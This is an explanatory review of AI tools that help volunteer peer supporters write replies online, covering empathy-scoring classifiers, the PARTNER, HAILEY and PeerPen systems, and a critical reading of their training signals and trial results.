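# AI that assists human peer supporters instead of replacing them

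## Online peer support and the forms AI help for supporters can take

Online peer support is emotional or practical help that people with experience of distress give one another over the internet, mostly in writing. A support seeker asks for help, and a peer supporter answers. The supporter is a volunteer, not a clinician, and has often had similar troubles. Researchers and some platforms now offer supporters help from a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. The model can simulate a distressed person for practice, comment on a supporter's reply, suggest changes to it or write all of it. The supporter decides what to send.

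Peer support takes different forms on different services. *Young Adults’ Perceptions of 2 Publicly Available Digital Resources for Self-injury* describes TalkLife as an app for young people that resembles a social network. Users post to a live feed, file their posts under categories such as relationships or self-harm, and respond with comments or one-click "hugs". Reddit hosts forums such as r/depression and r/Anxiety, where any member may reply. 7 Cups connects people seeking support with volunteer listeners for text conversations. Koko passes short messages between anonymous users, and in 2022 it tested AI-written drafts on its live service. Text crisis lines are the most formal of these services. Crisis Text Line (2026) reports that its volunteers handled more than 1.5 million conversations in 2025 and that it has trained more than 125,000 people. Crisis volunteers don't need to have lived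 through what the texter is going through, so they are peers only in a loose sense.

Peer support settings also differ in timing, which matters for any tool that assists the supporter. *From Social Network to Peer Support Network* separates asynchronous places such as forums, where a reply can wait, from synchronous ones such as chat rooms. A forum member can spend an hour on one answer, but a crisis volunteer has to respond while someone waits.

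Peer support differs from therapy, in which a therapist assesses a patient, plans a treatment and carries professional responsibility for it. *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself* (Sim and Choo, 2025), an interview study with 20 trained supporters in Singapore, attributes the difference to mutuality, knowledge from experience and the absence of hierarchy. Supporters borrow clinical techniques such as active listening and validation (telling someone that a feeling makes sense), but they usually have much less training in them than therapists do. The boundaries are unclear even to insiders. One interviewee's lecturer, for example, told her that she was not doing the right kind of peer support.

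### Why supporters struggle

Many people who answer posts on open forums have little or no training. Volunteers on 7 Cups had to improvise ways of coping because formal training and feedback fell short, according to earlier research that Sim and Choo cite. Trained supporters also struggle. All 20 of the Singapore interviewees had some training, though in one case the onboarding for a church programme amounted to a "chit-chat session". Three worried about saying the wrong thing, three had trouble writing replies that were empathetic and did not sound robotic, and five spoke of burning out. One described going over every word three or four times and feeling empty afterwards. Another said he could "no longer have the emotional empathy to really write a proper message". These counts include only people who raised a problem in an open conversation, so they are a poor guide to how common it is.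 Many interviewees also found the work rewarding.

When peer supporters are unsure what to say, the person seeking help may get a clumsy reply or none at all. In *Effectiveness and Experiences of Online Mental Health Peer Support for Young People*, a review of 38 studies, Yuan, Davidson and colleagues (2026) quote a young person who comes across unanswered posts about sexual abuse, does not reply because they do not know what to say, and then feels bad about it. Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) write in *PEERPEN* that many members of online mental health communities want to help but never reply because they fear doing harm.

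Some of the strain on supporters has little to do with wording. A second paper, *I'm Not Able to Be There for You* (Sim and Choo, 2026), examines who carries responsibility. It appears to draw on the same 20 interviews and so to add no independent evidence. Supporters often relied on their own judgement about when to break a confidence or bring in someone more qualified. Some organisations gave them protocols, phrasing guides and supervision, while others did little more than remind them to look after themselves. Some interviewees liked the idea of AI that offered editable templates, phrasing suggestions or summaries of earlier conversations, but resisted the idea of AI replacing them. Phrasing help would make it easier to start a reply, but it would not make up for missing supervision, and it could add work because supporters would have to catch the AI's mistakes.

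### Whether unassisted peer support helps seekers

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Digital peer support interventions for people with mental health conditions* (Croke, Tyler and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 29 controlled studies with 5,825 participants. It reports effects as standardised mean differences, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. People who received peer support ended up a little over a quarter of a standard deviation less depressed than the comparison group (−0.28, 95% confidence interval −0.42 to −0.14). The effect on anxiety was larger (−0.47), while gains in quality of life (0.14) and social functioning (0.18) were smaller.

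These are modest benefits, mostly measured against usual care or a waiting list. The reviewers judged 13 of the 29 studies to be at high risk of bias, although leaving those out barely changed the depression result. Only five studies reported on safety. The studies tested organised programmes for people with a confirmed or probable mental health condition, and professionals took part alongside the peers in 15 of them. Encouragingly, programmes that peers ran alone did about as well, but a programme with trained peer counsellors is quite different from strangers replying to each other online.

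A trial of TalkLife comes closer to that situation. In *Use of a Mobile Peer Support App Among Young People*, Kruzan, Whitlock and colleagues (2022) assigned 131 people aged 16 to 25 who self-injured to two groups. One was to use the app for eight weeks, posting or commenting at least three times a week, and the other was to receive weekly information by email. The app group reported slightly less self-injury, averaging 1.30 against 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 7, and a stronger sense of belonging. The groups did not differ in urges to self-injure or interest in therapy, and people who used the app more did not improve more. The result needs some caution because, despite random assignment, the app group started with markedly higher social connectedness, and the analysis of self-injury did not adjust for that. Participants described the app as both helpful and harmful.

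Peers can harm one another in online support. Yuan and colleagues found mostly positive outcomes among young people, but weaker effects and more problems where nobody moderated the exchange or no professional was involved. Some forum users described competing over whose self-injury was worse. There is very little evidence on online peer support for people in acute crisis. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a scoping review, found seven studies of text-based crisis help, only one of which examined peers helping each other.

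Online peer support probably does some good on average, but its quality varies widely. A fair evaluation of an AI tool for supporters would compare an assisted reply with what the same volunteer would have written alone, or with no reply, since the message might have gone unanswered.

### Four forms of AI help

All the arrangements below are human-in-the-loop: a person reviews, edits or rejects what the AI proposes before it reaches anyone. They differ in how much of the message the AI supplies. In an invented example, a man writes on a forum: "I lost my job three weeks ago. I still get dressed every morning so my wife won't notice. I'm so tired of pretending." A volunteer who once lost a job herself wants to answer him.

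**Practice before a conversation.** Some weeks earlier, the volunteer may have practised with a simulated seeker, a language model that plays a distressed person. She typed replies, the model answered in character, and a coaching program may have commented on how she was doing. When the man posts, no AI reads his words or helps her reply, so the practice affects the exchange only through what she learned. She may have picked up bad habits if the simulated seeker was unrealistic, but her mistakes during practice didn't affect a real person in distress.

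An AI can comment on a reply that a peer supporter has already written. Suppose she drafts this reply to a man seeking support: "Sorry to hear that. You should just tell her, it'll be fine." She asks for feedback before sending it. The AI points out that the reply gives advice before acknowledging how worn out he is, and that she cannot know things will be fine. It doesn't suggest new wording, so she has to revise the reply herself or decide that the comment is wrong and send the original.

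**Suggested edits during writing**, which researchers call just-in-time feedback, appear while the supporter is still composing. For example, the AI might propose replacing "it'll be fine" with "Keeping that up every morning sounds exhausting." The supporter can accept the sentence, reject it or change it. HAILEY, a system that Sharma and colleagues built, gives this kind of help, as does one of the two functions of PeerPen, an experimental writing tool that Kim and colleagues put inside a copy of Reddit's interface. That function strikes through the words it would remove in red, shows its proposed text in green, and lets the user decide on each change separately. The finished message mixes the supporter's words with the AI's, and a few days later she might not remember which sentences were hers.

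In draft generation, the AI reads the man's post and writes a complete reply, which the volunteer may edit, send or discard. PeerPen's other function does this. The draft gives her a place to start, which matters if she would otherwise stay silent. Kim and colleagues note that a largely complete text can turn the user from a writer into someone who evaluates what the system wrote. Suppose the draft contains the sentence "I've been there too." This is true of this volunteer, but the model had no way of knowing that and could have written the same sentence for a supporter for whom it was false. She can catch such errors if she reads carefully, but if she is tired and twenty posts are waiting, she may glance at the draft and send it with little real review.

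| Form of help | Who chooses the content | Who writes the words | Who presses send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with a simulated seeker | Supporter | Supporter | Supporter |
| Comments on a finished reply | Supporter, with prompting from the AI | Supporter | Supporter |
| Suggested edits during writing | Supporter, plus AI ideas she accepts | Supporter and AI | Supporter |
| Whole draft | AI, unless the supporter changes it | AI, plus any edits by the supporter | Supporter |
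| One-on-one chatbot | AI | AI | AI |

Real systems can combine these forms of help. In the study behind *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), for instance, trained supporters talked with a simulated seeker while a language model suggested replies.

The last row of the table is a different kind of service, a one-on-one chatbot, which is an AI system that talks to the seeker with no human supporter in the conversation. When a supporter sends an AI draft without reading it, the result is little different in practice, though a person still chose to answer this man. Someone who opens a chatbot usually understands that a machine will reply, but on a forum he will assume that a person wrote to him unless the message carries an AI label, a notice that AI wrote it or helped to write it. If the platform is also running an experiment, informed consent becomes an issue too, meaning his agreement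 after someone has told him what will happen, what the risks are and how to decline. Research institutions generally send plans for such experiments to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on people before it begins.

### Expressed and perceived empathy

Studies of these tools often report that a message became "more empathetic". This can refer to expressed empathy, which a rater or a classifier (a program that sorts or scores text) finds in the wording, or to perceived empathy, which the seeker feels on receiving the message.

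A reply can sound warm and still leave the recipient feeling unheard, even when no AI is involved. For *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, LaForge, Teo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 39 young adults in Oregon with a history of suicidal thoughts, 26 of whom had used a crisis text line. A recurring complaint was that replies felt generic or pasted in. One texter, whom the paper calls Bernadette, remembered being told that she was brave for reaching out. A rater could reasonably score that line as warm, but Bernadette wanted a response to the specifics of what she had shared, and felt that the counsellor "didn’t react to it or really fully read it".

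This affects how much any later result can show. A tool that adds validating phrases can raise the expressed empathy score of every message on a platform while making the messages more alike, which is close to what the texters in Oregon disliked. Perceived empathy also depends on things outside the text. If a seeker learns that AI drafted a reply, the same words may feel different. A seeker who feels understood tonight may also be no less depressed next month, so studies need to measure symptoms separately.

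### What the evidence has to answer

Researchers can test fairly easily whether the help improves messages. They can give the tool to some supporters and not others, then have raters compare the replies for expressed empathy, safety and good sense.

To find out whether an AI tool helps seekers, researchers have to ask the people who receive the messages how they felt and, ideally, how they were doing some weeks later. That means working with people in distress on live services, where consent becomes a serious problem. A tool might also help by getting more posts answered, even if individual answers didn't improve.

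It is hardest to measure whether an assisted message still counts as one person's support for another. For the man who lost his job, part of the support is knowing that somebody read his post and took trouble over it. If AI supplied the sentences, he may feel cheated, or he may not mind so long as a person cared enough to send them. Once people know that AI help is available, they may also start to suspect messages that somebody wrote entirely alone, an effect Kim and colleagues call authorship spillover. Their 15 participants anticipated this effect after trying PeerPen, but did not observe it in a community.

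## How software scores empathy and suggests edits

Software can steer a supporter towards more empathic replies only if it has a way to score them. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that several later tools depend on. The classifier takes a support seeker's post and a reply, and rates the empathy expressed in the reply from 0 to 6. The researchers worked with clinical psychologists to adapt older scales to text, since those scales were designed for face-to-face conversations where a rater could also hear tone of voice.

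### The 0–6 scale

The scale has three components, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and the total is the sum of those scores. The examples below are all replies to the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

| Component | What the reply does | Weak (1 point) | Strong (2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Expresses the supporter's own warmth or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
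| Interpretations | Shows an understanding of what the seeker feels or has been through | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Asks about feelings or experiences that the seeker did not mention | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A supporter who describes her own similar experience also earns 2 points for interpretation. A reply that contains only advice, facts or abuse scores 0.

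The man who lost his job still gets dressed every morning so that his wife won't notice. Suppose one volunteer replies, "It'll be fine. Just tell her." The reassurance scores 1 point as a weak emotional reaction. The advice scores nothing, and the reply neither names his feelings nor asks about them, so the total is 1.

Suppose another volunteer writes, "Keeping that up every morning must be exhausting. What happened?" She puts his feeling into words, which earns 2 points for interpretation, and her general question earns 1 for exploration. She says nothing about her own feelings, so her total is only 3 out of 6, though most people would probably prefer her reply. To reach 6, she would have to say how sad she felt and ask a more specific question, which might make the message sound overdone.

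To train the classifier, the researchers hired eight crowdworkers, coached them by phone and had them rate 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, about 70% from TalkLife and the rest from Reddit. The raters also highlighted the words they based each rating on. Their agreement averaged 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable, since earlier studies of empathy in face-to-face therapy had reached about 0.60, but the labels still contain a good deal of personal judgement.

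The classifier consists of three models with the same design, one for each component. Each model uses two copies of RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into numerical representations. One copy processes the post and the other processes the reply. An attention layer then combines the two representations, so that the model processes the reply in the context of the post. Each model outputs a level of 0, 1 or 2, along with the words that support it.

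On TalkLife replies, the classifier matched the human label 80% of the time for emotional reactions and 87% of the time for both interpretations and explorations. These figures overstate its skill because most replies contain no interpretation or exploration. Based on the label counts, a program that always answered "none" would be right about 78% of the time on interpretations. On macro-F1, a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones, the classifier scored 74 out of 100 for emotional reactions, 67 for interpretations and 73 for explorations.

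Some of the classifier's errors follow a pattern. It sometimes mistook "You are not alone" for a strong interpretation, and it mistook questions such as "Do you want to talk?" for explorations. It could also miss a brief "Sorry to hear that!" before a list of instructions.

Sharma and colleagues then ran the classifier on 235,000 TalkLife conversations. Replies averaged only 1.09 out of 6. Supporters did not get better with time, and their emotional reactions fell by 36% over three years. This is the best argument for giving supporters feedback, since they did not seem to learn from experience alone. In a very small demonstration, three people who received feedback based on the scale raised their average score from 0.8 to 3.0.

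### PARTNER rewrites a reply sentence by sentence

A supporter who learns that her reply scored 1 still has to work out what to write instead. Sharma, Lin and colleagues built a model called PARTNER to suggest new wording, described in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (2021). Nobody had a large collection of unempathic replies paired with better versions, so the team used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from a numerical reward.

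PARTNER's state consists of the seeker's post and two consecutive sentences of the reply. It takes two actions at once, choosing a position and writing a sentence to put there. It has six options for the position: inserting a sentence before, between or after the two sentences, replacing either one, or stopping and leaving the text alone. Replacing a sentence with an empty one deletes it.

The policy, the part of the model that chooses actions, is adapted from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Its starting weights came from DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on Reddit conversations. The same network selects the position and generates the sentence.

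Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the model on pairs of weaker and stronger replies. They made each pair by taking a highly empathic reply and removing its empathic sentences.

During reinforcement learning, each edit earns a reward with four terms:

$$r = 1.0\,r_e + 10.0\,r_f + 0.1\,r_c + 0.1\,r_m$$

- The empathy term is $r_e = f_e(\hat{R}) - f_e(R)$, the classifier's score for the rewritten reply $\hat{R}$ minus its score for the original reply $R$.
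- The fluency term is $r_f = p_{LM}(\hat{R})^{1/N}$, where $N$ is the number of words. It is a kind of average probability that GPT-2 assigns to each word, so garbled text earns less.
- The coherence term, $r_c$, is the average probability that the new sentence belongs with the sentences around it. A separate classifier estimates this after training on sentences from the same reply and sentences from unrelated replies.
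- The mutual information term is $r_m = \lambda \log p(\hat{R}|S) + (1-\lambda) \log p(S|\hat{R})$, where $S$ is the seeker's post and $\lambda$ is 0.5. It rewards a close fit between post and reply. "I understand how you feel" could answer almost any post, so it gives little clue to which post it answers and earns less.

The researchers chose the weight in front of each term by trying 0.1, 1.0 and 10.0. The fluency term is a small fraction, so it affects the reward less than its large weight suggests. In the team's comparison of five systems, the gap between the most and least fluent changes the reward by roughly 0.3, while one extra point on the empathy scale adds 1.0. Coherence can add at most 0.1. The effect of mutual information is harder to estimate this way, but removing it lowered the average empathy gain only from 1.64 to 1.61 and left the measure of specificity almost unchanged.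 PARTNER therefore probably learns mostly from the classifier's empathy score.

*Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from HAILEY, the tool that shows supporters PARTNER's edits as clickable buttons. A seeker writes, "My job is becoming more and more stressful with each passing day." The supporter drafts, "Don't worry! I'm there for you." PARTNER suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!"

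The draft gets 1 point when scored by hand, because it hints at concern but contains no question and no sign of understanding the seeker's situation. The new version keeps that point because it still includes "I'm there for you", and it gains 2 for a strong interpretation. The total rises from 1 to 3, so the empathy term is 2.

In training, the model would then compare the whole reward $r$ with $b$, the average of the previous 100 rewards. It adjusts its parameters to reduce this quantity:

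$$J = -(r-b)(\log p_{pos} + \log p_{sent})$$

$p_{pos}$ and $p_{sent}$ are the probabilities the model assigned to the position and the sentence. Both become more likely in similar situations if the edit's reward was above the recent average, and less likely if it was below.

PARTNER also suggests adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. This is advice phrased as a question, and the scale gives no points for advice. But the classifier sometimes labels other questions as explorations by mistake, so a sentence like this could get points it shouldn't. For HAILEY, the team filtered the training data further and let the model offer several alternatives, so a supporter who dislikes one suggestion can ask for another.

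PARTNER raised empathy scores by 1.64 points on average. The next-best system, which ignored the supporter's draft and wrote its own reply, raised them by 1.21. The researchers used the same classifier to reward PARTNER and to grade it, which weakens this comparison, so their human evaluation is more informative. Graduate students in clinical psychology preferred PARTNER's rewrites to those of the other systems for both empathy and specificity, but they chose rewrites by people with clinical training over PARTNER's about 80 to 90% of the time.

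### Feedback on what a reply is for

PARTNER can make a reply warmer, but it has no explicit goal for the conversation. In *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors*, Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues (2024) present a model that comments on a transcript more as a supervisor would. They designed the feedback with senior psychotherapy supervisors who each had more than 20 years of experience.

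The model classifies each message a counsellor wrote as appropriate or in need of work. If a message needs work, the model generates feedback on what the counsellor's goal should be at that point and how to get closer to it. The feedback also identifies which of eight skills to improve, such as reflections, questions or validation, and includes an alternative reply. It can also include praise for skills the counsellor used well. For "It'll be fine. Just tell her," the feedback might be that the volunteer first needs to find out what the man fears will happen if his wife knows, with a suggested question about that.

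The training data came from 400 conversations between crowdworkers. GPT-4 drafted feedback on them, and two mental health professionals reworked it. Experts preferred the reworked feedback to feedback they wrote from scratch in 61% of cases and had no strong preference in another 20%. In the finished dataset, 42% of the counsellors' messages needed improvement.

Chaszczewicz and colleagues used these annotations to fine-tune Llama-2 13B, an open model from Meta, then used the model to check its own feedback. The model generates several versions of the feedback on a message, each with a different alternative reply. The software replaces the original message with each alternative and runs the model again. A version scores well if the model gives a high probability that its alternative is appropriate.

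The researchers trained the model on pairs of the best and worst versions using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the model more likely to produce the preferred text in each pair and less likely to produce the rejected text.

A model that grades its own feedback can easily repeat its mistakes, so the researchers showed experts pairs of feedback from 20 conversations. The experts preferred the higher-scoring feedback 63% of the time, the lower-scoring feedback 8% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. The model's scores therefore agree with expert opinion reasonably well, at least when the gap between two versions is large.

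The team cared most about the worst feedback, since bad advice could teach a novice bad habits. Among the worst 1% of outputs, the average expert rating rose from 2.61 to 3.16 out of 5 after the extra training. In a separate test on 20 conversations, experts agreed in 90% of cases that the feedback would help train novices, compared with 100% for feedback that GPT-4 and the experts had produced together. That is a good result for a fairly small model, but a novice without a supervisor may not be able to tell which feedback to ignore.

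### The models behind PeerPen

*LLUMI* (Kim, Ajit and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind PeerPen's drafting and revising functions. Both start from Mistral-7B, an open model small enough for a platform to run on its own machines, so the platform would not have to send posts about suicide to an outside company.

The team collected more than 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. They trained the drafting model in three stages:

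1. The model learned to imitate popular comments. For each post, the researchers took up to three of the highest-scoring comments, provided each had a score of at least 2. A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. This gave 42,503 examples.
2. The model learned from preference pairs through DPO. The researchers paired comments from the top 2% by score with comments from the bottom 15% in the same thread, and required a gap of at least 15 points. They also paired popular human comments with the model's own earlier attempts, which they marked as the rejected text. This stage used 4,390 pairs.
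3. Crowdworkers on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, rated replies for readability, empathy, connection, actionability and safety. The researchers turned these ratings into another 675 pairs and ran DPO again.

To train the revising model, they had GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, rewrite Reddit comments to be more supportive, and Mistral-7B learned to produce similar revisions. This training did not use votes as a preference signal. When someone asks for help, the system also looks up similar posts and gives the model the improved comments on those posts as examples. They instructed GPT-5-nano to use a natural Reddit tone and to avoid clinical language and recommending crisis hotlines. Leaving out hotlines may make a reply sound less formulaic, but it is a risky default on a forum about suicide.

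In PeerPen, Kim and colleagues break each revision into separate insertions and replacements, the same kinds of edit that PARTNER makes.

In the final round, crowdworkers rated the drafting model's replies 4.06 out of 5 for connection, compared with 3.97 for GPT-5-nano's and 1.94 for the original Reddit comments. Kim and colleagues report this as a 109% improvement over Reddit, up from 48% in the earlier round. Most of that apparent progress came from raters scoring the Reddit comments more harshly, as their rating fell from 2.69 to 1.94 while the model's rose only from 3.98 to 4.06.

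The researchers also tested the drafting model on counselling questions from outside Reddit, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The drafting model scored slightly above GPT-4 for overall quality but gave unsolicited medical advice more often than any of the three larger models in the comparison.

Crowdworkers preferred the revising model's version to the original comment in 173 of 211 comparisons, or 82.0%. They preferred GPT-5-nano's revisions in 85.4% of its comparisons. The revised comments averaged 112 words and the originals 33, so some raters may just have preferred a fuller answer.

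They were less convinced that the revision still sounded like the person who wrote the comment. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it 2.89 for keeping the content and 2.67 for keeping the style. The researchers correctly conclude that the model preserves meaning and style about as well as GPT-5-nano does, but GPT-5-nano scored only 3.10 and 2.71. For a tool meant to help people say what they already want to say, these scores are more worrying than the 82% is reassuring.

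### Looking empathic and being helpful

These training signals come from crowdworkers, clinical experts and forum members, not from asking seekers whether a reply helped. A model can therefore do well on all of them without helping seekers.

The reply "I feel really sad for you. This must be terrifying. Are you feeling alone right now?" strings together the strong examples from the empathy scale, so it scores 6 as an answer to the post about an anxiety attack. It would probably score nearly as high if sent to the man who lost his job, although it mentions neither his job nor his wife. The people who complained to LaForge and colleagues about crisis text lines disliked this kind of message.

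The scale also gives points for shared experience, even when the model has made the experience up. Some people who tried HAILEY objected that its suggestions assumed they had been through the same thing as the seeker. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) argues that language models still do poorly in situations that call for lived experience, and presents a method of choosing training data around it. Better data might help a model write more fitting sentences about shared experience, but it wouldn't make them more truthful.

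Sharma and colleagues, who developed the classifier, acknowledge that expressed empathy may differ from the empathy a seeker perceives. They argue that asking people in distress to rate replies carries ethical risks, and that psychotherapy research has found a strong link between expressed empathy and good outcomes. They also have some evidence from seekers on TalkLife, who gave strongly empathic replies 45% more likes than replies without empathy. Seekers were also 79% more likely to start following a supporter within a day if the reply had scored at least 1.

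This is a decent reason to think the scale captures something seekers value. It doesn't show that raising the score would help them, partly because the pattern differs between the scale's three components. Replies with strong explorations received 44% fewer likes than replies with no exploration, but 47% more answers, probably because people tend to answer a question instead of liking it. Likes therefore can't validate the whole scale.

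A more serious problem is that the correlation comes from replies that people wrote on their own. Someone who writes "that must be exhausting" without help has usually read the post and thought about it, and the seeker may be responding to that attention as well as to the words. If software supplies the sentence, the score rises even when the supporter has barely read the post, so the link between scores and likes could weaken. Slight evidence already suggests that scores and human judgement can diverge when supporters get feedback. When Sharma and colleagues let 30 supporters see their own empathy scores, the classifier and the human raters gave conflicting results about whether it helped.

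Reddit votes are a weaker guide to seekers' views than likes on TalkLife. Many of the comment pairs in PeerPen had to differ by at least 15 points. The seeker can account for at most 2 of those points, by upvoting one comment and downvoting the other, so at least 13 must come from other people.

Kim and colleagues admit that votes may reflect popularity, visibility or "what feels good to bystanders", and that they did not measure effects on people in distress. They defend using votes because they come from real interactions in a well-moderated community, cost little to collect, and work best alongside direct human ratings and expert review. This defence is reasonable up to a point, and some of those bystanders have presumably been in the seeker's position. But the human ratings they added came from paid crowdworkers, who were also bystanders.

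A platform could get closer by training on the seeker's own likes, or by asking a question such as "Did this help?" after each reply. But the people who felt worst might be the least likely to answer, so a model trained on the answers would learn mostly from everyone else.

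## Experiments on help given while a supporter writes

The most informative experiment on live writing help is the trial of HAILEY, a tool that offers PARTNER's edits as clickable buttons. Between April and September 2021, Sharma and colleagues recruited 300 TalkLife users and gave the tool to a randomly chosen group of them. The trial is a good test of whether AI suggestions change what volunteers write, but it can't show whether people in distress were better off, because no seeker received the replies. HAILEY's model is also descended from GPT-2 and is now very old, so the trial's numbers are a poor guide to what a current model would do.

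### How the HAILEY trial worked

TalkLife showed an invitation to users who had just replied to someone's post, because the researchers wanted active supporters. The researchers randomly assigned people who clicked on it to write with or without HAILEY. 139 people completed the task with the tool and 161 without it. Their average age was 26, and about 62% came from the United States. Almost a third said they had no experience of peer support, although they had come from a peer support app.

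Both groups began with a brief lesson on three ways to express empathy, which match the three components of the classifier's scale. Two of the lesson's examples, "This must be terrifying" and "Are you feeling alone right now?", are also the scale's examples of strong replies. Everyone therefore learned roughly what kinds of replies the classifier scores highly before they started writing.

Each participant then answered ten real TalkLife posts, one at a time. The researchers had drawn 1,500 posts from 2012 to 2020 and divided them into 150 sets of ten. They used the same sets for both groups, so neither group had easier posts to answer. The whole task took about 21 minutes on average, and a typical reply was 26 words long.

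People in the HAILEY group saw a prompt above the text box offering help. They could click it at any time, even before typing anything. If the box was empty, the tool had no reply to edit, so it supplied the opening sentences, which is close to generating a draft.

The researchers ran the trial on a separate site that looked like TalkLife's chat, instead of in live conversations. They told participants in the consent form that nobody would post their replies and that they could leave at any time. The University of Washington's IRB classed the study as exempt, a category for low-risk research that does not need full review. TalkLife gave permission to use the old posts.

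The team also removed posts about suicide and self-harm by searching for patterns such as "commit suicide" and "cut". This protected the participants, but the trial therefore provides no evidence about the posts where a bad reply could do the most damage.

### A small improvement in expressed empathy

Replies written with HAILEY scored 1.77 out of 6 on average, compared with 1.48 for replies written without it. Sharma and colleagues report this as a 19.60% increase, which sounds large because the starting score was low. The difference is 0.29 points, about what would result if three replies in ten each gained one point, for example by adding the question "What happened?"

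Fifty other TalkLife users also compared 1,390 pairs of replies, where both replies in a pair answered the same post. They judged the assisted reply more empathic in 46.87% of pairs, the unassisted reply more empathic in 37.40%, and the two equal in 15.73%. Excluding ties, they judged the assisted reply more empathic about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean that the tool made no difference.

HAILEY helped more when people were getting tired. Scores fell in the last five replies by 26% without HAILEY but only 5% with it, according to the supplement to Sharma and colleagues' preprint. A volunteer with a long queue of posts might benefit more than the average participant did, although twenty minutes of writing is a mild test of fatigue.

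### How supporters used the suggestions

Sharma and colleagues could sort 116 of the 139 people who had access to HAILEY into clear patterns of use. Of these, 26 never asked for help, 7 asked once, 65 asked often and 18 asked on every post. Among the 65 who asked often, 42 inserted suggestions directly into their replies by clicking on them, 12 took an idea and reworded it, and 11 used none of the suggestions. One participant who had trouble getting started wrote that the feedback "gave me a point to start my own response".

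Only three people asked the AI for feedback every time and always used it. The researchers take this as a sign that supporters did not rely too heavily on the AI. The University of Washington's *AI can help people be more empathetic about mental health* (2023) similarly describes supporters using the feedback as inspiration and not following it blindly. The counts only partly support this, since frequent users were more than three times as likely to insert a suggestion with a click as to reword it. Supporters who clicked may still have read the suggestion and agreed with it. To measure over-reliance properly, the researchers would have had to plant some bad suggestions and count how many people accepted them.

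People might also use the suggestions less outside a study. The instructions "strongly recommended" that participants always check them, but 26 never did.

About 63% of the people who had the tool found its feedback helpful, 78% wanted something similar on TalkLife or a platform like it, and 70% said they felt more confident about writing supportive replies. The other group's exit survey did not include the confidence question, so there is no comparison for that figure. A lesson on empathy followed by ten practice replies might make people more confident even without AI.

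Participants could flag posts or feedback as inappropriate or unsafe. They flagged 2.9% of the 1,939 pieces of feedback they requested, mostly for being irrelevant. The researchers thought six of all the flags deserved closer attention. One concerned a post that got past the filter because its writer had spelled "cut" as "c u t". Two concerned suggestions, one containing a term related to self-harm and the other the insulting sentence "It's a bad face". The other three concerned swear words.

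Two worrying suggestions in 1,939 requests is about one in a thousand. That is low for an old model, but such suggestions would still appear regularly on a busy platform. Supporters are supposed to catch them, and some in this trial did, but the number they missed can't be determined from the flags.

### Assisted supporters compared with AI alone

The supplement also compares the trial's replies with replies that PARTNER wrote without a supporter and with TalkLife users' original replies to the same posts. Raters judged whether a human, a computer or both had written a reply, a measure the researchers call authenticity. The table also includes an extra group of 30 people who saw only empathy scores for their drafts.

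| Source of the replies | Average empathy score (0–6) | Authenticity |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies on TalkLife | 1.11 | not given |
| Participants without AI | 1.48 | 69.55% |
| Participants with HAILEY | 1.77 | 65.38% |
| PARTNER alone | 2.10 | 36.49% |
| Participants who saw only scores | 2.24 | not given |

Even this old model could write replies that looked empathic without a human's help. Raters preferred PARTNER's own replies to unassisted ones 48.20% of the time, compared with 46.87% for replies written with HAILEY's help. Sharma and colleagues argue that the supporter added authenticity, because people much more often recognised the replies PARTNER wrote alone as the work of a computer. They conclude that only the combination of human and AI achieved both high empathy and high authenticity.

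Authenticity here means only that a reply looks as though a person wrote it, not that the writer read the post carefully or meant what they sent. A less favourable reading of the HAILEY result is that raters often failed to notice that software had contributed, though some of those replies contained no AI text. The low figure for AI alone may reflect the limits of GPT-2 more than those of AI in general. Newer models write much more fluently, so readers would find their replies harder to recognise as AI-written.

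### How far the result can be trusted

The main weakness of the empathy score is that the researchers judged the trial with the same classifier they had trained PARTNER to score highly on. They say this overlap probably explains why PARTNER alone scored so highly, and it may also have raised the scores of replies that contain PARTNER's sentences.

The researchers answer this objection with the second evaluation, which used human raters, and their answer holds up fairly well. The gap in classifier scores was 0.24 standard deviations. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen assisted reply would score higher than an unassisted one about 57% of the time. Human raters judged the assisted reply more empathic about 55% of the time, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The classifier may exaggerate the effect a little, but people noticed a difference too. However, the raters were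 told to ignore whether a reply was appropriate when they judged empathy, so a warm reply that missed the point of the post could still win.

There is a statistical problem as well. Each person wrote ten replies, but the tests treated all 3,000 replies as independent. Replies by the same person tend to be alike, so they carry less information than replies by ten different people. A standard correction divides the test statistic $t$ by

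$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of replies per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores for replies by the same person. For the classifier result, $t$ was 5.46 and $m$ was 10. The result would remain statistically significant at the usual 5% level unless $\rho$ were above about 0.75, which would be very high. The human preference result, with a $t$ of 4.15, is less secure, since a correlation of about 0.4 would be enough to undo it. The improvement is therefore probably real, but less certain than the very small p-values in the paper suggest.

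The HAILEY group also received more encouragement. Participants were repeatedly instructed to use suggestions that made a reply "more supportive and empathic", and the offer of help stayed above the text box as they wrote. These reminders could account for some of the 0.29-point difference. A third group with a plain reminder and no AI would have separated their effect from the AI's.

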